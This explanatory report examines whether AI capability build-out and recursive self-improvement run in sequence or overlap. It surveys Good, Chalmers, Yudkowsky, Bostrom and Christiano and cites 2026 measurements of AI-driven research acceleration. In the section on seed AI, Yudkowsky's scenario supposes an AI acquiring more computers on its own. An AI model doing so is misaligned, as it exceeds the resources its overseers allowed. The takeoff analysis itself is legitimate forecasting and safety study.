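# Capability build-out and recursive self-improvement in AI: sequence or overlap

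## What the two models say and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved mainly because people have used more computer chips, data, money and researchers to build them. This kind of growth is called capability build-out. AI systems now also do some of the research that produces their successors. They write code, run experiments and sometimes propose the next experiment, and a better system does this work better. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help build the next.

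People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether capability build-out and recursive self-improvement happen in sequence or overlap. In the build-out-first model, people raise AI's capability, and self-improvement starts to matter only once AI passes some threshold. In the overlap model, self-improvement starts early and grows gradually while the build-out continues.

If the sequence is right, a forecaster can extend the trend of recent years, and most of the uncertainty is about when AI will cross the threshold and break the trend. If the processes overlap, some feedback is already present in recent years, its share is rising, and the trend bends early. As an invented example, suppose outside inputs alone add 10 points a year to a capability scale, for a total of 50 after five years. If AI's help raises that 10-point gain by 10 percent in the first year, then by 20, 40, 70 and 100 percent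 in the following years, the total is 74. After two years, though, the gap is only 3 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. In a July 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave forecasting as their reason for studying RSI. They wrote that capabilities had grown rapidly for five years and that they wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration.

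### The inputs to AI progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represent AI progress as a network in which each input feeds others. One input is training compute, the computing power used to produce a model. Another is experimental compute, which is used for research trials. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. A third input, algorithmic efficiency, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a better method halves the compute required. Cunningham and colleagues collected the growth figures in the table from other researchers.

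| Input | Recent growth | How build-out supplies it | How feedback can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 | Companies and investors buy chips | AI products earn revenue that buys more chips |
| Experimental compute | About 3.3 times a year for chips in total | Companies and investors buy chips | AI products earn revenue that buys more chips |
| Data | Hardly any public estimates | People write, label and sell it | AI generates training data, and wider use of AI yields more |
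| Human research labour | Staff at leading companies: 2 to 3 times a year | Companies hire | AI raises each researcher's output or does the work instead |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times a year for pretraining, the first long stage of training; up to 10 times for the whole process | People devise better methods | AI finds better methods |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses four times as much training compute as the year before, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold, as though it had kept the old methods and used twelve times the training compute. This calculation treats more chips and better methods as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that pretraining efficiency has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the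 largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones, so part of the gain from better methods may depend on having more chips.

The most important feedback loop in their account runs through the last row of the table. A better method yields a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps find further methods. The loop doesn't require buying more hardware. Whether it accelerates or dies away depends on how strongly each step drives the next.

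Chips that a company buys with revenue from its AI products are harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues count them as part of an economic feedback loop, since the AI's capability generated the revenue. But the AI has not improved anything itself. It has earned money that people spent on hardware, much as a railway might spend its fares on more track. That is closer to build-out, and if it counted as RSI, then RSI would have begun when a company first bought chips with revenue from an AI product. This case matters less for now because outside investors still finance most of what AI companies spend.

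Another input that has grown quickly of late is inference compute for research, the computing power that runs AI systems while they do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This compute is part of both the build-out and the feedback, because people buy the chips and AI does the work on them.

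### Sequence and overlap

In the build-out-first model, AI's help is too slight to change the pace of progress until its research ability reaches some threshold, so capability follows the outside inputs. In this model, feedback becomes the main driver of progress above the threshold, and further build-out matters much less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines.

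*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several different thresholds that writers in this tradition have set for recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after an AI had reached significant general intelligence. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the critical threshold at AI that can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which is lower and much easier to test.

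In the overlap model, feedback begins while AI does only a small part of the research and strengthens as that part grows. Chips, data and people still matter throughout, and there is no such handover. Feedback need not eventually dominate. A shortage of some input could keep it modest for years, or it could stay modest for a long time and then strengthen quickly.

Early examples of AI helping AI research do not settle which model is right. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists some small ones, including AI that found better optimisation methods for training neural networks in 2016 and AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. These are compatible with the build-out-first model, which allows for feedback that leaves the trend unchanged. The two sides disagree about whether AI's contribution is large enough to change the trend before any threshold, and about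 how much build-out still matters once AI does most of the research.

### Measuring capability

AI capability has no natural unit, so whether a curve of its progress bends depends on the measure plotted. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, covers only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models released years apart can be compared on the same graph. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an internal version called the AECI. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that ECI scores rise by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute and by about 15 with each tenfold increase. A steady rise in points therefore corresponds to a steady multiplication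 of the resources behind it.

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR gives a model a range of tasks, times how long skilled people need for each, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model has even odds of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. METR then began to run out of tasks and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its tests could measure. Cunningham and colleagues regard both measures as flawed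 and use the ECI in their own calculations.

### Four events that mark "the start of RSI"

People who say that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, or is still years away, may mean any of four events. The earliest is the first measurable feedback, when AI's help detectably speeds up AI progress. By late 2026 there was evidence of this at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

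Crossover is the point after which AI contributes more to further AI progress than people do. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham quotes, gives a usable test called "parity", which is met when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. As a rough check using METR's figures, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, removing AI would reduce the present pace by between a quarter and a half. Removing the people would almost certainly reduce it more. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover, unaided, a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent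 of the published technique's gains.

Anthropic's own figure is also below crossover, though it measures something slightly different. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that the share AI completed with only high-level supervision was 26 percent in August 2026, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year. AI's share of the progress may differ from its share of the work, because the remaining tasks may determine whether the rest was worth doing.

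Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter condition. It means that capability growth would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as chips and staff, stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, with many caveats, that feedback in 2026 was too weak for this, though it was getting stronger.

Full automation of AI research is reached when AI can produce its successor without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish having this ability from using it, because a company might keep its researchers for legal reasons or out of habit even after AI could do their work as well and as cheaply. They also warn that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because a fully automated laboratory can still slow down if each new idea is enough harder to find than the last. Acceleration could also come before full automation, while people still do part of the work,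 so the two have no fixed order.

The table sets the four events against the evidence of late 2026.

| Event taken as the start of RSI | State in late 2026 | Conclusion about order |
|---|---|---|
| First measurable feedback | Reached at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | RSI began while build-out was still growing fast: overlap |
| Crossover | Not reached | Build-out has led so far and RSI is still to come: sequence |
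| Self-sustaining acceleration | Not reached, by the rough calculation of Cunningham and colleagues | RSI is still to come: sequence |
| Full automation of AI research | Not reached | RSI is still to come: sequence |

Two people can accept every entry in the middle column and still disagree about whether build-out and RSI overlap. Someone who dates RSI from measurable feedback will conclude that they do, while someone who dates it from full automation will conclude that build-out comes first. If they also expect the same rate of progress next year, they may disagree only about what "RSI" means. Asking both for a numerical forecast, such as how fast capability would grow in 2027 if the supply of chips stayed flat, would help show whether they disagree about anything else.

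### Who uses which definition

This disagreement is common because definitions of RSI vary so widely. In their July note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill found that people agree only that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, require full autonomy. They define RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor, and write that "we are not there yet". Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" kind, in which AI companies' productivity rises and the gains compound.

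AISI avoids part of the confusion by using two terms. It calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation" (R&D is research and development), and gives RSI as a common name for the end of that process, when no human intervention is needed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses RSI for the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Journalists have used both senses. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. In September, also at Axios, Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reserved it for AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

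Two further definitions depend more on what gets improved than on how much people still do. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, requires that a gain raise the system's capacity to produce later gains. Under this test, an AI that tunes the same program a hundred times has only optimised it repeatedly. The test is demanding, but it identifies what makes the process recursive, which a looser definition can miss. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that Yudkowsky meant something narrower in 2008, an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that automated research is a different process with different consequences. Lermen may well be right about the history, but by 2026 most people arguing about RSI were discussing automated research.

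The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies in much the same way. GovAI uses it for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but no physical process could follow them for long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, so forecasting an explosion in the first sense does not imply forecasting one in the second. Cunningham and Whitfill eventually chose to give RSI no technical meaning, and to ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it could sustain an acceleration.

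## The case that capability is built first and self-improvement follows

### Good's argument

The build-out-first model grew out of an argument about a machine that nobody has yet built. I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument is very short, and it breaks down into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
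2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, without the gains dying away.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many later quotations omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

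Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4, which Good left unstated, does not. Each machine might design a better successor, but with a smaller improvement each time, until the gains become negligible.

The argument also starts from a machine that already outdoes every human being. It makes no claim about weaker machines, so it gives no grounds for concluding that their help with research is unimportant. The idea of a sequence comes from Good's surrounding account. In his abstract, people design the first ultraintelligent machine after learning more about the brain or human thought, while later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had set a looser condition, expecting the explosion once a machine was "good enough" to put to work designing a better one. Read literally, this condition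 allows for a machine that is still worse than people at everything else.

### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers developed Good's paragraph into a fuller argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes three levels of machine and argues separately for each step up. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, assuming no "defeaters" such as war or a decision to stop.

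| Level | Definition | Why Chalmers expects it | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average person | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too | The brain may depend on something that machines cannot reproduce |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent person | Developers can improve the method that produced AI | The method may not allow improvement |
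| AI++ | As far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse | Each AI+ designs a better successor, as in Good's argument | Gains may shrink from one generation to the next |

The step to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software might not qualify, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably does qualify, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and developments since 2010 have supported his view on this point.

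For the step to AI++, Chalmers needs a "proportionality thesis", which fills the gap in Good's step 4. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also considers a case in which the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

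He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people can greatly affect what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. This evidence is weak because Turing worked with other people's mathematics and engineering, and nobody has observed a long chain of designers each building the next.

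Chalmers also concedes that, in principle, the recursive path need not start at the human level, since a much less intelligent system could begin it if it could improve itself. He restates the argument by replacing general intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, and suggests programming as a candidate. He doubts that there will be self-improving systems below human level. But his restated argument ties the threshold for self-improvement to skill at building AI, and a machine could acquire that skill well before it matched people at everything else.

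### Seed AI and returns on reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea an engineering form with seed AI, a program designed from the start to inspect and rewrite itself. It begins with limited abilities, so people do most of the early work on it. Once it is good enough at AI design, it takes over that work. Present-day language models do not fit this description very well, because they mostly help people build a separate successor.

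Yudkowsky defended the idea in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later published as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that claimed to be about to "take over the world" through its own improving tools, and he asked what would give anyone even slight confidence in such a company. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. This is the strictest form of the build-out-first model. People have long used tools to make better tools, and Yudkowsky thought that even a great deal more of that would not start an explosion.

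Yudkowsky's fullest treatment came five years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting its improvements in itself. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics for this return and describes three cases.

If k is below 1, the process dies out. The argument that k is below 1 is that many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal gain. Suppose, for example, that the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work done. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 3 units of ability. If it adds those 3 to its next round, it does 1,003 units of work and gains about 3.001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

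If k is slightly above 1, AI takes on a small part of the world's intellectual work, then a larger part as it gets cheaper, and economic growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the world economy to eventually double every one to twelve months.

Yudkowsky's view is the third case, in which k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. An AI can rewrite its software or get access to more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He expects high returns mainly because an AI could do the equivalent of enlarging its brain or speeding up its neurons. People could never use the gains from farming, science and computers to do this, so he expects an AI's growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

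This is a good reason to expect faster growth than in the human record, but it doesn't establish how much faster. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that growth would either stall or accelerate sharply, because a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. Yet the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while reinvesting its output, as he acknowledges in setting out the second case, so steady growth is evidently less of a coincidence than he suggested. The 2013 paper more cautiously presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

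### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument well known outside this small circle. Its central equation, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* presents it, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little progress. Progress accelerates if effort rises faster than recalcitrance.

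Bostrom divides the effort to improve an AI system among the system itself, the project developing it, and the rest of the world. Crossover comes when the system contributes more than the other two combined. In his account, the takeoff begins earlier, when the system reaches the level of an individual human. In between, people still do most of the work, and their effort probably grows because the system's promise attracts money and researchers. After crossover, the system is the main source of effort, so any gain in its ability directly increases that effort.

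In Bostrom's account, build-out comes first up to the human level. The machine's efforts to improve itself then overlap with people's efforts until crossover, the point after which the machine drives most of its own improvement. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* oversimplifies his view by grouping him with Yudkowsky as writers who expect self-improvement to start at a threshold.

A worked example in the book makes the overlap easy to see. Suppose that people supply a constant effort, c, which on its own would double the system's capability, I, every 18 months. Suppose also that the system supplies effort equal to its capability, and that recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises. The equation is then

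dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

At crossover, I equals c and capability grows twice as fast as people alone could make it grow. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability would become infinite 18 months after crossover, though Bostrom notes that physical limits would prevent this. He used the combined equation only from crossover onward, but running it backward gives the figures below.

| AI's effort as a share of people's | Time before crossover | Growth rate compared with people alone |
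|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 years | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 3.7 years | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 2 years | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 10.5 months | 1.5 times |
| 100% | Crossover | 2 times |

On these assumptions, feedback builds up over years, with no sudden change at crossover. Someone with a good measure of capability would probably notice it well before then, and forecasts that ignored it would become less and less accurate.

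Bostrom's other reasons to expect a sudden change concern recalcitrance. Researchers might have every part of a working system except one insight, and until they found it, the system would improve only as fast as people could improve it. Or an AI might have two ways of solving problems, one specialised and one general, and always use whichever gives the better answer. The general method could improve for years without any visible effect, because the specialised one still gave better answers. Once the general method pulled ahead, the whole system would start improving at the general method's faster rate.

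Both cases are possible, but neither is specific to AI. The first working steam engines were crude pumps, and engineers improved them for generations before one could pull a train. A reader makes a similar objection to Bostrom in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, pointing out that missing insights could hold back any technology but rarely do so on a large scale.

Another of Bostrom's reasons is "overhang", meaning resources that already exist when human-level AI arrives and that it can use immediately. For example, it might read the whole internet. An objection in another comment from the same discussion is that developers would probably have used such an obvious resource before reaching human level. This objection has held up well, because developers trained language models on internet text long before the models could do research, and AI companies now spend heavily on computing.

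The guide also questions the assumption that interest and money speed up research. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress that the guide plots show surprisingly little response. One technology proves little about AI, but the example weakens Bostrom's case for very fast growth before crossover, because that case relies partly on new funding.

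### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate a threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a reactor, k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but when k is above 1 it grows until someone stops it.

The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction occurred in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Yudkowsky recounts that Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Fermi's team inserted neutron-absorbing rods to hold it back, then withdrew one rod six inches at a time. At each stage the neutron level rose and settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. Although the neutron multiplication factor,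 k, was only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes and rose about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

The neutron level grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi was safe because he understood the process. Someone who had only extended the earlier graph of neutron levels, or kept adding bricks to see what happened, could have caused a disaster.

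Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual takeoff, argues in general that very powerful AI will follow AI that is only slightly less powerful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied with the example of the nuclear pile. An almost critical pile did exist "one hour earlier," he said, and there were weaker piles as well, but they produced hardly any net power. His example suggests that precursors can exist without having a proportionate share of the final effect.

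But the same history shows that the approach to criticality was measurable. A pile below criticality multiplies the neutrons supplied to it by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron level therefore rises steeply before the threshold, and anyone with a neutron counter can measure the rise. Experiments on the weaker piles were very informative even though those piles could not serve as power stations.

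Yudkowsky's warning about extrapolation still holds despite this reply. A forecaster who looks only at AI's effects on the wider world, such as economic growth, might see little until late, but should see more by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The comparison can't show how long the interval would be, because that depends on how fast k rises, and k for AI research may keep changing as the remaining problems get harder. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy here, and that nobody understands AI design as well as Fermi understood uranium.

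### Human brains and human culture

The other comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection built the human brain over millions of years. Then, with little change to the brain, people developed farming, writing, science and industry in roughly ten thousand years. On this reading, capability came first, and rapid growth followed once it was sufficient.

One lesson Yudkowsky draws from this history is that later improvements in intelligence do not seem to have been exponentially harder than earlier ones. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human cortex has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the difference in what the two species can do is far greater than fourfold.

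The other lesson is that people can design things much faster than evolution can. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years a generation. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Vinge had already noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people solve many problems far faster than natural selection does.

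In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. An AI might likewise be close to the final design and still achieve very little.

Christiano replied in the same exchange that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so the human ability to build a power station was a side effect that could appear abruptly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he argued that it should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, agreeing that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim at general ability. But he still thought evolution was evidence about the space of possible designs. A fairly small number of genetic changes had opened up a huge range of new skills, so he concluded that changes of that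 kind must exist for AI developers to find.

Gradualists also reply that culture must have overtaken biology as the main source of human progress when the two were changing at about the same pace, and accelerated afterwards. If culture had been changing much faster before then, it would already have taken over. By the same reasoning, when machines take over research from people, progress should at first continue at about the pace people had set.

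This is persuasive if the pace of cultural change rose smoothly, but less so if one change to the brain, perhaps one that made complex language possible, took it from much slower than biological evolution to much faster. The archaeological record gives some support to both views. Early humans were making stone hand axes well over a million years ago, so culture and brain growth overlapped for a very long time. But the axes changed so little that anyone forecasting from them would have missed the later acceleration in culture.

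The human case is also an unclear precedent. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Individual human intelligence has changed little, while techne has grown enormously. The fast phase of human history therefore came from knowledge and tools accumulated across many people, and is poor evidence about a single mind redesigning itself. It may be a better guide to many AI systems working in a company, where people and machines share code and results.

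The evolutionary comparison makes it credible that a modest change in design could greatly change ability, and that an early overlap could last a long time without affecting the trend. It gives much less reason to think that AI developers would miss the change coming, because they test their systems constantly and the rise in METR's time horizon passed through a series of intermediate models.

### Feedback too weak to change a forecast

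The build-out-first model is easiest to defend when it allows for weak feedback below the threshold. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but far too small to matter in a forecast.

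Early attempts at self-improving AI fit the same pattern. The subject was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI research. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that attempts to build a system that would learn and improve indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Critics had begun to call the hope a "bootstrap fallacy". We would expect these failures if every program fell below the capability threshold for self-improvement, but also if no such threshold existed. The record therefore supports the claim that capability is built first better than the claim that self-improvement follows.

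The case for a threshold depends on AI's contribution to research rising sharply. It could plausibly do so because research involves long chains of steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. Suppose a project has 100 steps and nobody checks the AI's work. If the AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes 0.6 percent of projects. At 99 percent it completes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it completes 90 percent. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase the share of projects AI completes. A task that AI cannot do at all can also hold up the rest of the research, so AI's contribution could rise sharply once it can do that task.

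In Bostrom's example, AI's effort grows in direct proportion to its capability and reaches a tenth of people's effort 3.7 years before crossover. If it grew with the tenth power of capability instead, so that doubling capability multiplied effort about a thousandfold, it would reach that level only 4.4 months before crossover. A forecaster relying on yearly data could easily miss this stage. The two models of AI progress can therefore have the same equation and differ only in how steeply AI's usefulness for research rises with its capability.

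However, AI becomes useful more gradually than the figures for unsupervised projects suggest, because people can work alongside it. A researcher who checks each step can get a lot of value from a system that is right 95 percent of the time, long before the system could finish a project alone.

The most direct challenge to this version of the view is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, probably mostly because of AI. If the estimate is right, feedback had changed the forecast while people were still directing the research, though the change would be much smaller at the low end of METR's range. Bostrom's example should not be applied literally here, because his equation simply adds the two kinds of effort, whereas in practice AI's work depends heavily on people choosing what to pursue. Applied literally, it would put Anthropic within a year of crossover,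 or even at it.

Someone who holds the build-out-first model can accept METR's estimate and place the threshold higher, at the point where AI no longer needs people for any part of the research. Yudkowsky described a similar path in 2021 as one of several possibilities. A company first uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it "tentatively" helps to build smaller systems. The next generation is much better at redesigning AI, the company gives it ten times the computing power, and runaway progress follows. On that account, a doubled pace in 2026 is still part of the early stage, and the runaway progress should begin within a few AI generations of human researchers becoming unnecessary.

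## The case that the two phases overlap

### Delegation before takeover

Yudkowsky's path puts the decisive change close to the point where AI no longer needs human researchers. In *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Ajeya Cotra objects that popular accounts of the intelligence explosion focus on what follows that point and neglect what leads up to it. She thinks it is "probably too all-or-nothing" to picture AI progress in two phases, with people doing all the research in Phase 1 and an artificial superintelligence doing all of it in Phase 2. In that picture, extrapolating from the past predicts the pace of Phase 1 fairly well, while in Phase 2 years of progress might take days or weeks.

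Her post appeared in April 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Several researchers had told Cotra that handing simple tasks to such models made them meaningfully more productive. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one researcher put off coding until it came back. These are only anecdotes, and people can misjudge their own productivity, but her argument needs delegation to help only a little at first. It then goes as follows:

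1. People do almost all the research and delegate a small part of it to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build.
2. The next generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so people delegate more, and the generation after that gets a much bigger boost.
3. In every round, researchers delegate whatever they productively can, so the whole field keeps speeding up.
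4. If nothing fundamental blocks the loop, AI eventually does all the work of designing AI and carries on at a pace no human team could match.

The end state is close to Good's, but research might speed up a great deal before any machine outdoes people at everything. Anyone who forecast an AI milestone by assuming that people would do all the research should therefore expect it sooner.

Step 2 is the doubtful one, because a better model may be able to do many more tasks but not the ones that slow research down. Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before full automation and how much after.

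### Mediocre before excellent

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a general reason to expect a gradual build-up. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody usually makes it first. If the technology is very valuable, the worse version is valuable too, and people use it. AI that speeds up AI research slightly should therefore come first, followed by AI that speeds it up significantly, and then AI that speeds it up radically. Feedback then raises the rate of progress gradually.

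Christiano turned this into a forecast about the world economy, which now doubles roughly every 25 years. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He called this a "slow takeoff", which is confusing because doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, nearly seven times the present rate. He also argued that a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner, because weak AI would already matter. Yudkowsky objected that this follows only if both sides agree on when superintelligence will become possible, which they do not.

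Yudkowsky accepts that mediocre self-improvement will come before excellent self-improvement, but argues that the gap could be five days as easily as five years. He cites the nuclear pile and human evolution as cases where the mediocre stage was short compared with everything that preceded it.

In their 2021 exchange, the two made their disagreement precise by asking how long a given AI system, left alone, would need to improve itself into something vastly more capable. Both agreed that GPT-3 would never do so, and that a system needing two years would exist before one needing two hours. They disagreed about whether it would exist more than two years earlier. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve each year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the two-year system would finish its work long before human researchers could build the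 two-hour one. If the time needed instead drops from "never" to a matter of hours within a few months, the two-year system hardly matters. Cotra, who took part, summed up the disagreement as one about how long the time needed is when it first becomes finite.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed these arguments in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and mostly sided with Christiano. He thinks of research as a mixture of human and AI labour, and as AI improves, each breakthrough takes fewer hours of human work. That figure will fall to a thousandth of an hour before it reaches zero, and by then nearly all of the gain will have arrived. Yudkowsky could reply that any AI able to do two thirds of groundbreaking research could do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant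 professor for some problems. He says a sudden takeoff would require progress to be full of gaps, where AI helps a little, then improves for a long time without helping any more, and then becomes superintelligent, and he sees no particular evidence for such gaps.

The interns' work shows that research can be divided up. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, because hiring more interns does not speed up a laboratory much if work is always waiting for the professor.

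### The pace at the moment of takeover

In the discussion that followed the 2021 exchange, Christiano applied the gradualists' reasoning about culture overtaking biology to AI. He wrote that when AI takes over from people, it will be improving itself about as fast as people had been improving it.

A simple equation shows what he means. Let A be the capability of AI, h the progress people make each year, and r the yearly progress that each unit of capability adds:

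dA/dt = h + rA.

Capability rises in nearly a straight line while A is small, then exponentially. Crossover comes when rA equals h. By then the pace has doubled, as in Bostrom's example, whatever the values of h and r. If r is 0.1 and A starts at zero, AI is supplying about a tenth of the progress after one year, two fifths after five, and half after seven.

Christiano's own figures follow the same pattern up to the takeover. He expected efficiency to double every year with people alone and every six months once AI was doing most of the work. After that he expected each doubling to come faster than the last. (In the equation above the doubling time settles down instead. Christiano thought that form of the equation somewhat implausible for technology.)

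The claim is nearly true by definition if AI's contribution grows without a jump, because a quantity that rises smoothly past another must equal it at some point. It therefore adds little independent support for the overlap model. It is more useful as a challenge to the opposing view, since anyone who expects AI to contribute almost nothing until the takeover, and then far more, has to explain what would cause the jump.

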